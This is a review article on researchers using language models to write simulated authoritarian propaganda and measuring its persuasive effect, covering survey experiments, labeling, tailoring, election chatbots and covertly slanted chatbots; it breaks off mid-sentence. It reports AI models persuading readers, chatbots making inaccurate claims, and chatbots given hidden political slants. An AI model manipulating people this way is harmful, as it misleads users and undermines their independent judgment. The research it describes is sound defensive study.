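# Simulating authoritarian propaganda with language models, and the risk that the simulation becomes propaganda

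## What researchers simulate, and the two claims at issue

Propaganda is systematic communication meant to shape what people believe or do in the sender's interest, whether or not its statements are true. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used language models (AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that write new text in reply to instructions) to write propaganda articles and posts of the kind that authoritarian governments put out. They then measure how many readers the text persuades, examine how it works, or track how it spreads through an artificial social network. The aim is defensive, since propagandists have access to the same models and it helps to know what those models can do. But the researchers have to produce propaganda in order to study it, and in some of these studies real people read it.

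### Propaganda, disinformation and open persuasion

The word "propaganda" goes back to 1622, when the Vatican founded a congregation for propagating the Catholic faith. The congregation also worked against Protestantism, so the word lost its neutrality early, and in ordinary speech it still suggests lying. In *Propaganda & Persuasion*, a textbook whose definition AI researchers often borrow, Jowett and O'Donnell (2015) try to define the word neutrally, by its purpose. They call propaganda a deliberate and methodical attempt to shape how people perceive, think and act so that their response serves the propagandist.

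Jowett and O'Donnell also use purpose to distinguish propaganda from informing and open persuasion. Someone who informs wants the other person to understand, someone who persuades openly wants an outcome that meets both sides' needs, and a propagandist wants an outcome that serves the propagandist, whether the audience gains or loses. But readers cannot identify purpose from the text alone, a difficulty Jowett and O'Donnell concede when they remark that one person's propaganda may be another's education. For example, an aid worker and a foreign ministry could publish the same sentence about medicine shortages in a country under sanctions, and only the ministry's version might be propaganda.

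A researcher who has a language model write an article in the style of an Iranian front website wants to measure something and does not want anyone to believe the article. If propaganda is defined by its purpose, the article is therefore an imitation of propaganda. But a reader sees the same words they would see on the real website.

Disinformation is a narrower category than propaganda. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) reviews research on how non-democratic governments manage what people know. Its working distinction is that propaganda frames events and saturates the media with that framing, with or without falsehoods, while disinformation depends on demonstrably false claims. Jowett and O'Donnell also consider the source. They call propaganda "white" when it names its source correctly and tends to be accurate, "black" when it hides or fakes its source and deceives,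 and "gray" when it falls uncertainly between the two. They usually count disinformation as black, because it is both covert and false.

John Ford's wartime film of the battle of Midway is an example of white propaganda. Ford filmed the actual battle and audiences knew where the film came from, but its purpose was to stiffen American resolve. An example of black propaganda is the false Soviet story that the United States had developed the AIDS virus for biological warfare. A Soviet weekly ran it in October 1985, and versions of it later appeared in the news media of more than 60 countries.

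A fact-checker can refute the AIDS story, but there may be nothing to refute in an article that picks true facts and arranges them to frighten readers. For this reason, *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) treats propaganda as harder to detect than disinformation. An experiment that used only false claims would miss much of what propagandists do.

### Propaganda for citizens and propaganda for foreigners

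Authoritarian propaganda is propaganda made by or for a non-democratic government. Most political science research on it concerns messages to the government's own citizens. Talgatova identifies two themes in these messages. Some praise the regime. China's nightly television news, for example, mixes reminders of past foreign aggression with the achievements of the current leadership. Others turn attention elsewhere. During economic downturns, the Russian government has increasingly blamed outsiders, especially Western countries, for hardship at home. The volume can be very large. Talgatova cites a study of Douyin, the Chinese video platform, which found that accounts affiliated with the regime had produced 42.5 percent of the trending videos.

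Winning support is only one aim of state propaganda. Some of it is so crude and heavy-handed that it seems unlikely to convince anybody. According to one theory, a government fills public space with such material to display its strength, so that people who dislike the government conclude that protest is hopeless or dangerous. Political scientists call this hard propaganda. *The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, describes experiments in which exposure to hard propaganda lowered people's stated willingness to join an anti-government protest by six to seven percentage points in Venezuela in 2020 and in Türkiye in 2022. The effect fell to zero during Türkiye's 2023 presidential campaign, when opponents of the government had already mobilised. Because a poster can deter protest without changing anyone's opinion, a study that asked only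 whether people agreed with the poster could miss the effect that mattered to the government.

Threats are of little use in messages to foreigners, particularly when the sender hides. An American reader has no reason to fear the Iranian police and, if the operation is covert, would not know that Iran was involved. The text therefore has to persuade, or at least distract. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. This definition, too, leaves open whether the message is true. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran accounts that posed as Black Americans and as conservative American activists, and Iranian agents joined small Israeli chat groups to spread polarising content. In such operations, the propagandist sets up an apparent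 author, which Jowett and O'Donnell call a deflective source, and the audience judges the message by that author's credibility.

The two kinds overlap. Governments also run covert campaigns at home, and an operation supporting the Tanzanian government filed false copyright complaints against Tanzanian activists. State broadcasters openly address foreigners. But the difference in audience matters, because the best-known simulation of authoritarian propaganda is of the covert, foreign kind. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) had a language model write articles on topics taken from covert campaigns that originated in Iran or Russia, and showed them to American adults. "Authoritarian" there describes the presumed sender. The readers lived in a democracy with a free press, so their answers are weak evidence of how citizens of Iran or Russia respond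 to their own governments.

### How a model writes the text, and how an experiment measures it

In training, a program shows a language model vast quantities of existing text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that it gets better at predicting which word or piece of a word comes next. To write an article, the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece. A program draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the article is finished. This process produces text that fits whatever came before it in subject and manner, but nothing in the process requires the text to be true.

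The user steers the model by choosing the text it continues. With an older model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the user could supply a main point and a few sample articles, and the model would write another like them. Developers have since trained models to follow plain instructions, so Jose and colleagues could give three newer ones a thesis and ask for an article arguing it. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, with uneven success. Because the model chooses each piece of text partly by chance, the same request produces a different article every time, and some are better than others. A finding about "AI propaganda" is therefore nearly always an average over a set of articles, and how the researchers chose the set can change the result.

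Researchers mostly use survey experiments to find out whether such an article persuades anyone. They randomly assign respondents to see different material, with a control group that sees no article on the topic, and compare their answers. With enough respondents, random assignment makes the groups nearly alike in age, politics, education and previous opinions, including opinions the survey didn't ask about, so a sizeable difference in their answers must come from the article. Surveying people who had come across propaganda on their own wouldn't isolate its effect, since they may have looked for it because they already agreed with it.

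The usual outcome is thesis agreement, the share of respondents who agree with the main claim that the text was written to spread. The persuasive effect is then a subtraction:

effect = agreement among readers − agreement in the control group

Suppose that 30 percent of the control group agree with a claim, compared with 45 percent of those who read an article arguing for it. The effect is 15 percentage points. It would be wrong to report that the article persuaded 45 percent of its readers, because about 30 percent would have agreed without it. It would be correct to report that the article raised agreement by half, since 15 is half of 30, though this sounds much more dramatic. Summaries of this research do not always specify which of the three figures they use. Because of sampling error, a different group of respondents would have given a somewhat different number, so researchers report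 a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data.

An effect in percentage points describes a group. It doesn't show which readers changed their minds or whether they will still hold the new opinion next month.

### Three things that go by the name of simulation

In the work described so far, researchers simulate the message. They also use "simulation" for two other practices, "silicon sampling" and agent-based modelling. *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey of how political scientists use language models, lists these and the generation of material for experiments as three separate applications.

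In the first of these, the model writes text and people or other programs respond to it. Goldstein and colleagues showed the articles to people. Jose and colleagues ran theirs through classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise propaganda and its rhetorical techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to fear. A classifier can detect whether a text looks like propaganda but not whether it would convince a reader, and a text can easily do one without the other.

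Silicon sampling simulates the audience. The researcher describes a person to the model, for example by age, region and party, and has it answer survey questions as that person might. With enough of these personas, a researcher can run a whole experiment in an afternoon without anyone having to read a falsehood. But the results are predictions about people and need to be checked against data from real people. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025), which reviews this work at length, reports that simulated members of a social group tend to resemble one another more than the real members do.

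The most elaborate version simulates the network through which messages travel. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social platform with up to 100,000 agents, some of them ordinary users and others carrying out a planned influence campaign. The researchers run the same population with and without the campaign, and measure influence as the difference in how far the ordinary users' recorded attitudes move. The simulation shows how a campaign's posts reach users under a given set of platform rules. However, how much a post shifts a user's attitude depends on an update rule that the researchers fix before the run, and they state that the outcome does not estimate persuasion in the real world.

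"Simulated propaganda" can therefore mean a false article that thousands of real people have read, or one that no one has read. Anyone assessing the safety of the research first has to establish which meaning applies.

### The claims of Peng and Yang

In May 2025, Peng and Yang, communication scholars at Michigan State University, published their review of the use of language models in content analysis, surveys and experiments. They are broadly hopeful about all three uses but warn repeatedly about bias. In the part on experiments, they list five advantages of having a model write the material that participants see. Two are directly relevant to propaganda, and for both they cite the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues.

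One claim is that generated material lets researchers study subjects that are otherwise too harmful to study. Experiments on hate speech, disinformation and harassment are limited because they may hurt participants or the wider society. Peng and Yang argue that with a language model, researchers can construct such situations under control and test remedies without exposing people to real-world harm. They cite Goldstein and colleagues, who they say "simulated authoritarian propaganda in a controlled setting" with carefully crafted and culturally sensitive language. The argument has some merit, because a researcher who commissions a text can choose its target, keep it off public platforms and tell participants afterwards what was false in it, which nobody can do with a campaign already under way.

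Whether this avoids harm is a factual question, and "harm" covers at least two things. Participants may come away believing something untrue, and people outside the study may suffer later if the research is dual-use, meaning that a propagandist could use what was made for protection. Peng and Yang attach cautions to this passage about stereotypes in the models' output and about audiences' tendency to value a contribution less once they know a machine wrote it, but these cautions don't cover either kind of harm.

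The other claim, made by Peng and Yang, is that emotionally charged political messages had stronger persuasive effects. They credit this finding to Goldstein and colleagues and to a study by Fisher and colleagues, in which participants talked with politically biased models. They cite it to support their point that a language model lets researchers set the emotional tone of a message precisely. To test the claim about emotion, researchers would have to show respondents versions of one message that make the same argument but differ in how much fear, anger or pride they try to arouse. If a study shows only that an emotional article persuades people more than no article, the emotion may have contributed nothing.

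The value of much defensive work depends on whether emotional messages persuade more. Jose and colleagues, for example, trained classifiers to find techniques that include loaded language, flag-waving and appeals to fear. If emotional messages are more persuasive, such tools detect the most worrying propaganda. Otherwise, a calm article with a plausible list of facts could do as much damage and be flagged less often.

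## Experiments with written propaganda

The experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, which Peng and Yang cite, remains the most direct measurement of how well machine-written propaganda persuades readers. It used GPT-3, which developers have since replaced several times. Later experiments use newer models, but nearly all of them test ordinary policy arguments rather than propaganda. One exception is the survey in *Generative propaganda*, which used articles that a state-backed website had published before and after it adopted AI tools. The later work can still help show how much of the GPT-3 result holds up.

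### The GPT-3 experiment, step by step

The researchers started with six English-language articles of 151 to 308 words, which journalists or other researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. They had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic, 18 in all. They discarded output only if it was much shorter or longer than the real propaganda, so the basic comparison involved hardly any human selection.

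For each topic, the researchers also wrote a one-sentence thesis statement. One was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Another was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Three were about Syria: that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies there, that the United States had attacked the country to gain control of an oil-rich region, and that the United States had faked reports of a chemical attack to justify striking an air base. The last was that sanctions against Iran and Russia had helped the United States control businesses and governments in Europe. The researchers call several of these statements false or debatable, but others may be roughly true, so a reader who came to accept the claim about medical supplies, for example, had not necessarily been misled.

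In December 2021 the survey company Lucid recruited American adults, using quotas to match the population on geography and demographics. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or rushed through the survey, 8,221 respondents remained. Each respondent first gave an opinion on four of the six thesis statements without reading anything about them, then read articles on the other two topics and gave an opinion on those statements. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the same people served as the control group for some topics and as readers for others. After the survey, the researchers told respondents that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain false information.

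| What respondents had read | Agreed with the thesis | Difference from control group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
| GPT-3 articles, all of them | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-3 articles written from edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 points |
| Edited prompts, best of three articles per topic | 52.7% | 28.3 points |

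The original propaganda nearly doubled agreement with its claims, and GPT-3's articles came within four percentage points of it. Much of the remaining gap came from a few weak articles, including two of the three about the border wall. A person who read all 18 articles found two that never made the intended claim, and without those two the difference from the originals was no longer statistically significant. Because the original articles used as examples in the prompts contained typos and grammatical errors, the researchers also tested whether a fluent English speaker could improve the results by correcting the examples and stating the thesis plainly. This worked about as well as removing the two articles. The effects were fairly consistent across parties, demographic groups and news habits.

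The real propaganda set a low standard in some respects. Only 38.7 percent of its readers found it trustworthy and 52.4 percent thought it well written, and GPT-3's articles scored at least as well on both. More people agreed with the thesis than trusted the article, so some must have agreed without trusting it.

### Why the 52.7 percent figure is weaker than the rest

The last row of the table has attracted attention because it puts the machine ahead of the human propagandists. But the researchers chose the "best" article on each topic by checking which had produced the most agreement in this same survey. In a review of the experiment for the newsletter *Reasonable People* (2024), the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford considers the comparison meaningless, because discarding the articles that performed worse has to raise the average.

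Some of the increase would appear even if all the articles were equally persuasive. Suppose three articles each have a true agreement rate of 46 percent and 400 people read each one. Sampling error alone would typically move each result by two or three points, and the highest of the three would average about two points too high. On these assumptions, chance would account for about a third of the 6.3-point increase in the table. The rest could reflect real differences between articles, but only a second survey with new readers could confirm that.

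*The Disinformation Machine* (2024), a news article from Stanford HAI, which funded the work, attributes the figure of nearly 53 percent to editing the prompts and discarding articles that failed to make the intended point. The paper reports that figure only for picking the top performers.

A fairer test has people choose the articles before anyone knows the results. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) asked participants to read five machine-written messages each, about a smoking ban or an assault weapons ban, and pick the one most likely to persuade. Across the two topics, the chosen messages moved readers 0.94 points further on a 100-point scale than messages assigned at random, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 1.88. Human selection may therefore help a little. A propagandist could also test articles on a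 small audience and publish the most persuasive one, but should expect it to do somewhat worse the second time.

### How much persuasion the 23 points represent

Stafford's broader objection applies to the whole table. People in the control condition read nothing, while the others read an article asserting something and then answered whether they agreed with it. A respondent with no stake in Syrian oil might reasonably suppose that a claim about it could be true because they had just read it. Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants give the answer that seems to be expected of them. Bai and colleagues cite research finding that demand effects are uncommon in online survey experiments, which weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. Stafford also objects that nobody knows whether people clicking through a paid survey would act on the agreement they express, and this objection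 is harder to answer.

These doubts mostly concern the absolute size of the effect. The comparison between the original articles and GPT-3's is more reliable, because both sets of readers were in the same position and any wish to please the researchers would have raised both numbers. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the comparison. They identified each original article's main point, gave GPT-3 the passage stating it or their own summary of it, and then measured agreement with the summary. If they had misread an article, GPT-3's versions would have had an unfair advantage. They answer that GPT-3 also did well on trustworthiness and style, which is reassuring about the quality of the writing but doesn't show that they picked the right thesis.

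Goldstein told Stanford HAI that the experiment dealt with foreign policy, a subject people may not know much about or have settled views on, and that propaganda might move opinions less on a question such as which candidate to support in a two-party election. Respondents also read only one article per topic. Goldstein and colleagues argue that their estimates may be a lower bound on the persuasive potential of language models, since real campaigns can repeat a message many times and newer models write better. But real readers also see an article among competing stories and may skim it or never open it, and the survey removed those obstacles.

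### Policy messages and newer models

Bai and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford, ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Their paper appeared in 2025, but the models they tested were the older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants stated their support for a policy, read a message of roughly 200 words, and stated their support again. The control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. Compared with that group, the machine-written messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.62 points on a 100-point scale, for an assault weapons ban by 1.81 points, and for a set of four other policies, including a carbon tax, by 3.15 points.

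Messages by ordinary people did about equally well, at 3.36 points for the smoking ban and 2.35 for the weapons ban, even though the researchers had offered a $100 bonus for the most persuasive one. About 94 percent of those who read a machine-written message about the weapons ban thought that a human had written it. Readers rated whoever they thought had written the machine's messages as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers.

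These effects can't be compared directly with the 23 points, because the two experiments use different measures. Bai and colleagues report how far the average answer moved along a scale, while the 23 points are the change in the share of people on the "agree" side. If 23 readers in every hundred move one step, from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", and nobody else moves, the share who agree rises by 23 points, but the average on a scale from 0 to 100 rises by less than six. Goldstein and colleagues also analysed averages and found the same overall pattern, but comparing their headline figure with a policy study's overstates the difference.

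The rest of the difference probably comes from the subject matter. Most Americans already have an opinion about guns, but few have one about who controls Syrian oil. Bai and colleagues also used no misinformation, for ethical reasons, so their experiments can't show whether a false argument persuades as well as an honest one. Robb Willer, the study's senior author, says in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) that effects of this size wouldn't "destabilize society". He was more worried that the messages worked best on people who already supported the policy, which could deepen existing divisions.

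Would a much stronger model have done better? Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested this with 24 models, ranging from very small ones to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading commercial models when they ran the survey in spring 2024. They recruited 25,982 American adults, who read a single message or none and then gave their opinion on one of ten policy issues. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. The researchers describe the relationship with a logarithm:

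effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(size ÷ average size)

A model's size here is the number of adjustable values it contains. By this formula, each doubling in size adds about 0.9 points, so equal gains require ever larger increases in size. A curve that flattens even sooner fitted the data better, and it implies that a model ten times as large as the biggest in the study would gain less than one point. Some models small enough to run on a good home computer were about as persuasive as the commercial ones, and no model significantly outperformed messages human researchers wrote.

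The only feature of the messages that significantly predicted a model's persuasiveness was whether it had completed the task, meaning that the message was coherent, on topic and on the assigned side. The analysis was exploratory, but it fits the GPT-3 experiment well. In that experiment, a person closed most of the gap in persuasiveness between GPT-3's articles and the real propaganda by removing two articles that missed the point. A newer model would rarely write such articles, which would save the propagandist that work, but its articles would not necessarily be more convincing than GPT-3's best.

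Results for single messages by later models are consistent with a plateau in persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, some British participants read one 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model. The reported comparisons imply an effect of around seven points for each model. This slightly higher figure doesn't establish that models improved, because the issues and the country differ from those in the earlier experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes from the wider literature that AI systems persuade at least as well as non-experts and can match human experts in static text.

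### Telling readers that a machine wrote it

Compulsory labels would be an easy defence if readers discounted text they knew a machine had written. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,601 Americans in 2024 and reported the results in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant read a machine-written message on one of four policies: geoengineering, importing medicines, paying college athletes, or the liability of social media platforms. The researchers told a third of the participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told another third that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

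Support moved by 9.74 points on average. The change is measured from each person's answers before and after reading, without a control group that read nothing, so it isn't strictly comparable with the effects above. The researchers had also chosen little-discussed, non-polarising policies because they needed messages that would persuade.

The labels made no significant difference to how much the messages moved opinion, although 92 percent of the people who saw a label believed it. Messages with the AI label moved opinion 0.11 points more than messages without a label, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label is unlikely to remove more than about two of the ten points. Messages with the AI label moved opinion 1.04 points less than those with the human label, but this difference was not significant either. Only older participants reacted measurably worse to the AI label than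 to the human one. The groups also did not differ in how accurate they rated the message or how willing they were to share it.

This is good evidence that a label does little to make an accurate, well-argued message less persuasive. The researchers had corrected factual errors by hand, and the word "expert" in the label may have given the machine some authority. They also never told anyone that a government was behind the text, which is the fact a covert propagandist most needs to hide.

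Other studies of labels have had mixed results. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels make content seem less accurate but have limited other effects. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), participants in one experiment judged identical arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But people's opinion of a message doesn't reliably predict whether it changes their minds, which Gallegos and colleagues measured directly.

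Labels seem to affect images differently from text. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A plausible reason is that a fake photograph serves as evidence until a label discredits it, whereas the reasons in a written argument are the same whoever wrote them.

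Labeling a message as AI-written might even make it more persuasive. Walsh reports on experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, who gave participants arguments against their own position and told some of them that the author was an AI. Those participants were more open to the opposing view, apparently because they thought a machine was better informed and had no wish to persuade them. Tormala notes that the same openness could help misinformation spread.

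### Tailoring the message to the reader

Another common fear is that a model could exploit what the sender knows about each reader to write them a separate version of a message. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, built a web application that passed participants' demographic and political details to GPT-4, which wrote each person a message on the spot. Other participants received a message tailored to false details or the best generic message.

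On average across four issues, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that chance could explain. On sanctions against China, the tailored messages did clearly worse, at 7.29 points against 11.94. Giving the model nine facts about the reader did not make its messages more persuasive than giving it one. The researchers suggest that the model may have relied on a stereotype of each group, or that the strongest argument for a policy is the same for almost everyone.

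Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result on more heated subjects. In May 2024 they ran two experiments, one on immigration and one on schools, each with about 1,800 Americans. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position if they had one. Generic and tailored messages both moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments were large enough to detect a two-point difference between the two kinds of message, but found none.

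Whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive is not fully settled. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations, and personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one of its two studies. Messages personalised for someone unlike the recipient consistently did worst. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, citing a study of debates between people and a model. The experiments on single written messages don't support that claim, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as divided.

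A foreign propagandist who knows little about their readers loses little by sending everyone the same article. Tailoring the article to wrong guesses about those readers may work less well than not tailoring it at all.

### A planned experiment in Tanzania

All of these political experiments used readers in democracies, mostly Americans. An August 2024 conference abstract, *Examining the Evolution and Influence of Inauthentic State Messaging Campaigns* (Wack, 2024), describes a rare test of the propaganda that an authoritarian government aims at its own citizens. The test, an online survey experiment among Tanzanians, was then in preparation.

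The plan starts with tweets by people paid to defend the governing party, Chama Cha Mapinduzi (CCM). Wack's team sorts these tweets by propaganda strategy and uses them to train a model that answers tweets critical of the government. Participants would see replies by human propagandists or by an open-source model, which could show whether a cheap program can do the work of paid posters.

Wack plans to measure whether citizens can recognise pro-government propaganda, how much support they think the government has, and how accurately they remember details of its repression, but not whether they agree with a thesis. These outcomes suit domestic propaganda better than agreement does, because such propaganda can deter protest without changing anyone's opinion. Large numbers of pro-government replies, for example, might deter protest by making the government look more popular than it is.

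As of December 2026, there appear to be no published results. Tanzania has become a harder place to run the study. Piga Firimbi's *How disinformation was used to target protesters, activists and journalists in Tanzania* describes an apparently state-funded disinformation campaign that targeted government critics on X after the disputed 2025 election. The government also blocked internet access during and after the vote. An online survey can't reach anyone during a shutdown, and the people it reaches at other times may hesitate to tell a stranger what they remember about police violence.

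## Experiments with conversation

Someone who doubts a chatbot's claim can say so and get a response, while someone who doubts a claim in an article can only stop reading or carry on. Before each reply, the program gives the model the whole conversation, so anything the person has asked, conceded or objected to affects what the model writes. The model can answer an objection or switch to another argument, and each reply gives the person a reason to keep talking.

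In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that with GPT-4o, conversation moved British participants' opinions 2.94 points further than a 200-word message, making it 41 percent more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so participants probably saw far more text than the message's readers did. The larger effect may have come from the exchange itself or simply from the greater quantity of argument.

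### Chatbots in three elections

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), for which Lin and colleagues had chatbots campaign for candidates before real elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 citizens stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and the researchers then randomly matched each of them with a chatbot that advocated one of the two (*Artificial intelligence*, Nature Asia press release, 2025). The conversations had three rounds, and the model had instructions to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to the participant's stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

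Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. e-mc2.gr's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a reposted commentary, reports more than 5,800 participants for the three elections and 500 for the ballot measure.

In the American election, a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two to three points on a 100-point scale. The chatbots had more effect on opponents than on supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025), and the shifts on the ballot measure also reached double digits.

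Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they say realistically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. But these results are in points on a scale rather than votes, and a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump.

The small American effect fits Goldstein's expectation that a choice between two candidates would be harder to shift. The Canadian and Polish results fit less well, since those were national elections too. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than chatbots that supported their opponents, although the researchers had told every model to be factual.

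### Language models against champion debaters and canvassers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, supported a much harder comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, discussed it by text with a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The stranger was either a person or one of several leading models of 2025 and early 2026, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

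To find skilled human persuaders, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and identified the most persuasive tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In most of these groups, the best performers could win up to £1,000.

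| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group | Lead of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They became only one point more persuasive, which could be due to chance. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the average for the AI models.

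The models normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. These limits cut the models' output over a whole conversation from 1,900 words to roughly 350, and their checkable claims from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of checkable claims closely predicted how far opinion moved.

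Quantity therefore explains much of the models' lead over people. It may also explain why conversation is more persuasive than a single message, but neither study tested a single message as long as a conversation.

In the institute's study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This is some evidence on whether misinformation persuades, which Bai and colleagues did not test. In the earlier British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than when told to use facts. However, this was a weak test of lying, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

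The fourth experiment tested whether conversation could change people's actions as well as their stated views. After talking to a model or to one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This partly answers Stafford's objection that survey respondents may not act on what they say, although giving up part of a small bonus costs little.

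*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues' summary of that work, a conversation's effect on attitudes may not predict its effect on behaviour, and conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act. Researchers who measure only agreement could therefore misjudge which propaganda is most dangerous.

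### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

A year earlier, by contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that models and people persuaded about equally well. It combined 12 separate estimates from seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Because this figure measures only the difference between models and people, a value near zero doesn't mean that neither persuaded anyone.

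The estimates behind the average differed widely, and about three quarters of the variation between them reflected real differences between studies, not sampling error. When Hölbling and colleagues tested the model, the topic and the format separately, none explained a statistically significant share of the variation. When they entered all three into one equation, each seemed to matter. Single messages did worse than conversations by 0.49 standard deviations, political topics did worse than health topics by 0.22, and Claude models did worse than GPT-4 models by 0.24.

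These figures are fragile, as Hölbling and colleagues warn, because the equation estimates six quantities from only 12 data points. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Two of the three estimates for Claude come from one project, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). In one of its experiments, with 5,267 participants, the human side of the comparison was a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, and the chatbot did no better. Claude's apparent weakness may therefore have more to do with that project's design than with Claude itself.

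Experiments that vary one factor at a time are more informative. Comparing conversations with 200-word messages supports the finding about format. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points and the August 2024 version by 8.62, although the two were thought to be the same size. Further training by the developer can evidently make a model more persuasive without making it larger. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average, so tailoring helped little in conversation, as in most of the experiments with written messages.

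### How much remains after months

Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in the election experiments remained after a month. In the British experiments with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent remained after a month. These results make it less likely that participants were only giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

In the longest follow-up, which comes from the institute's study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the model nor the canvassers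 had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

A propagandist who wants to influence a vote would therefore gain little from one conversation the previous year. A conversation in the last week before the vote could matter much more, and so could a series of conversations, but these experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Chatbots with a hidden slant

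In most of these experiments, the model openly argued for a position. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues instead gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a GPT-3.5 chatbot to help with a task. The researchers had given some of the chatbots a liberal or conservative slant without telling the participants.

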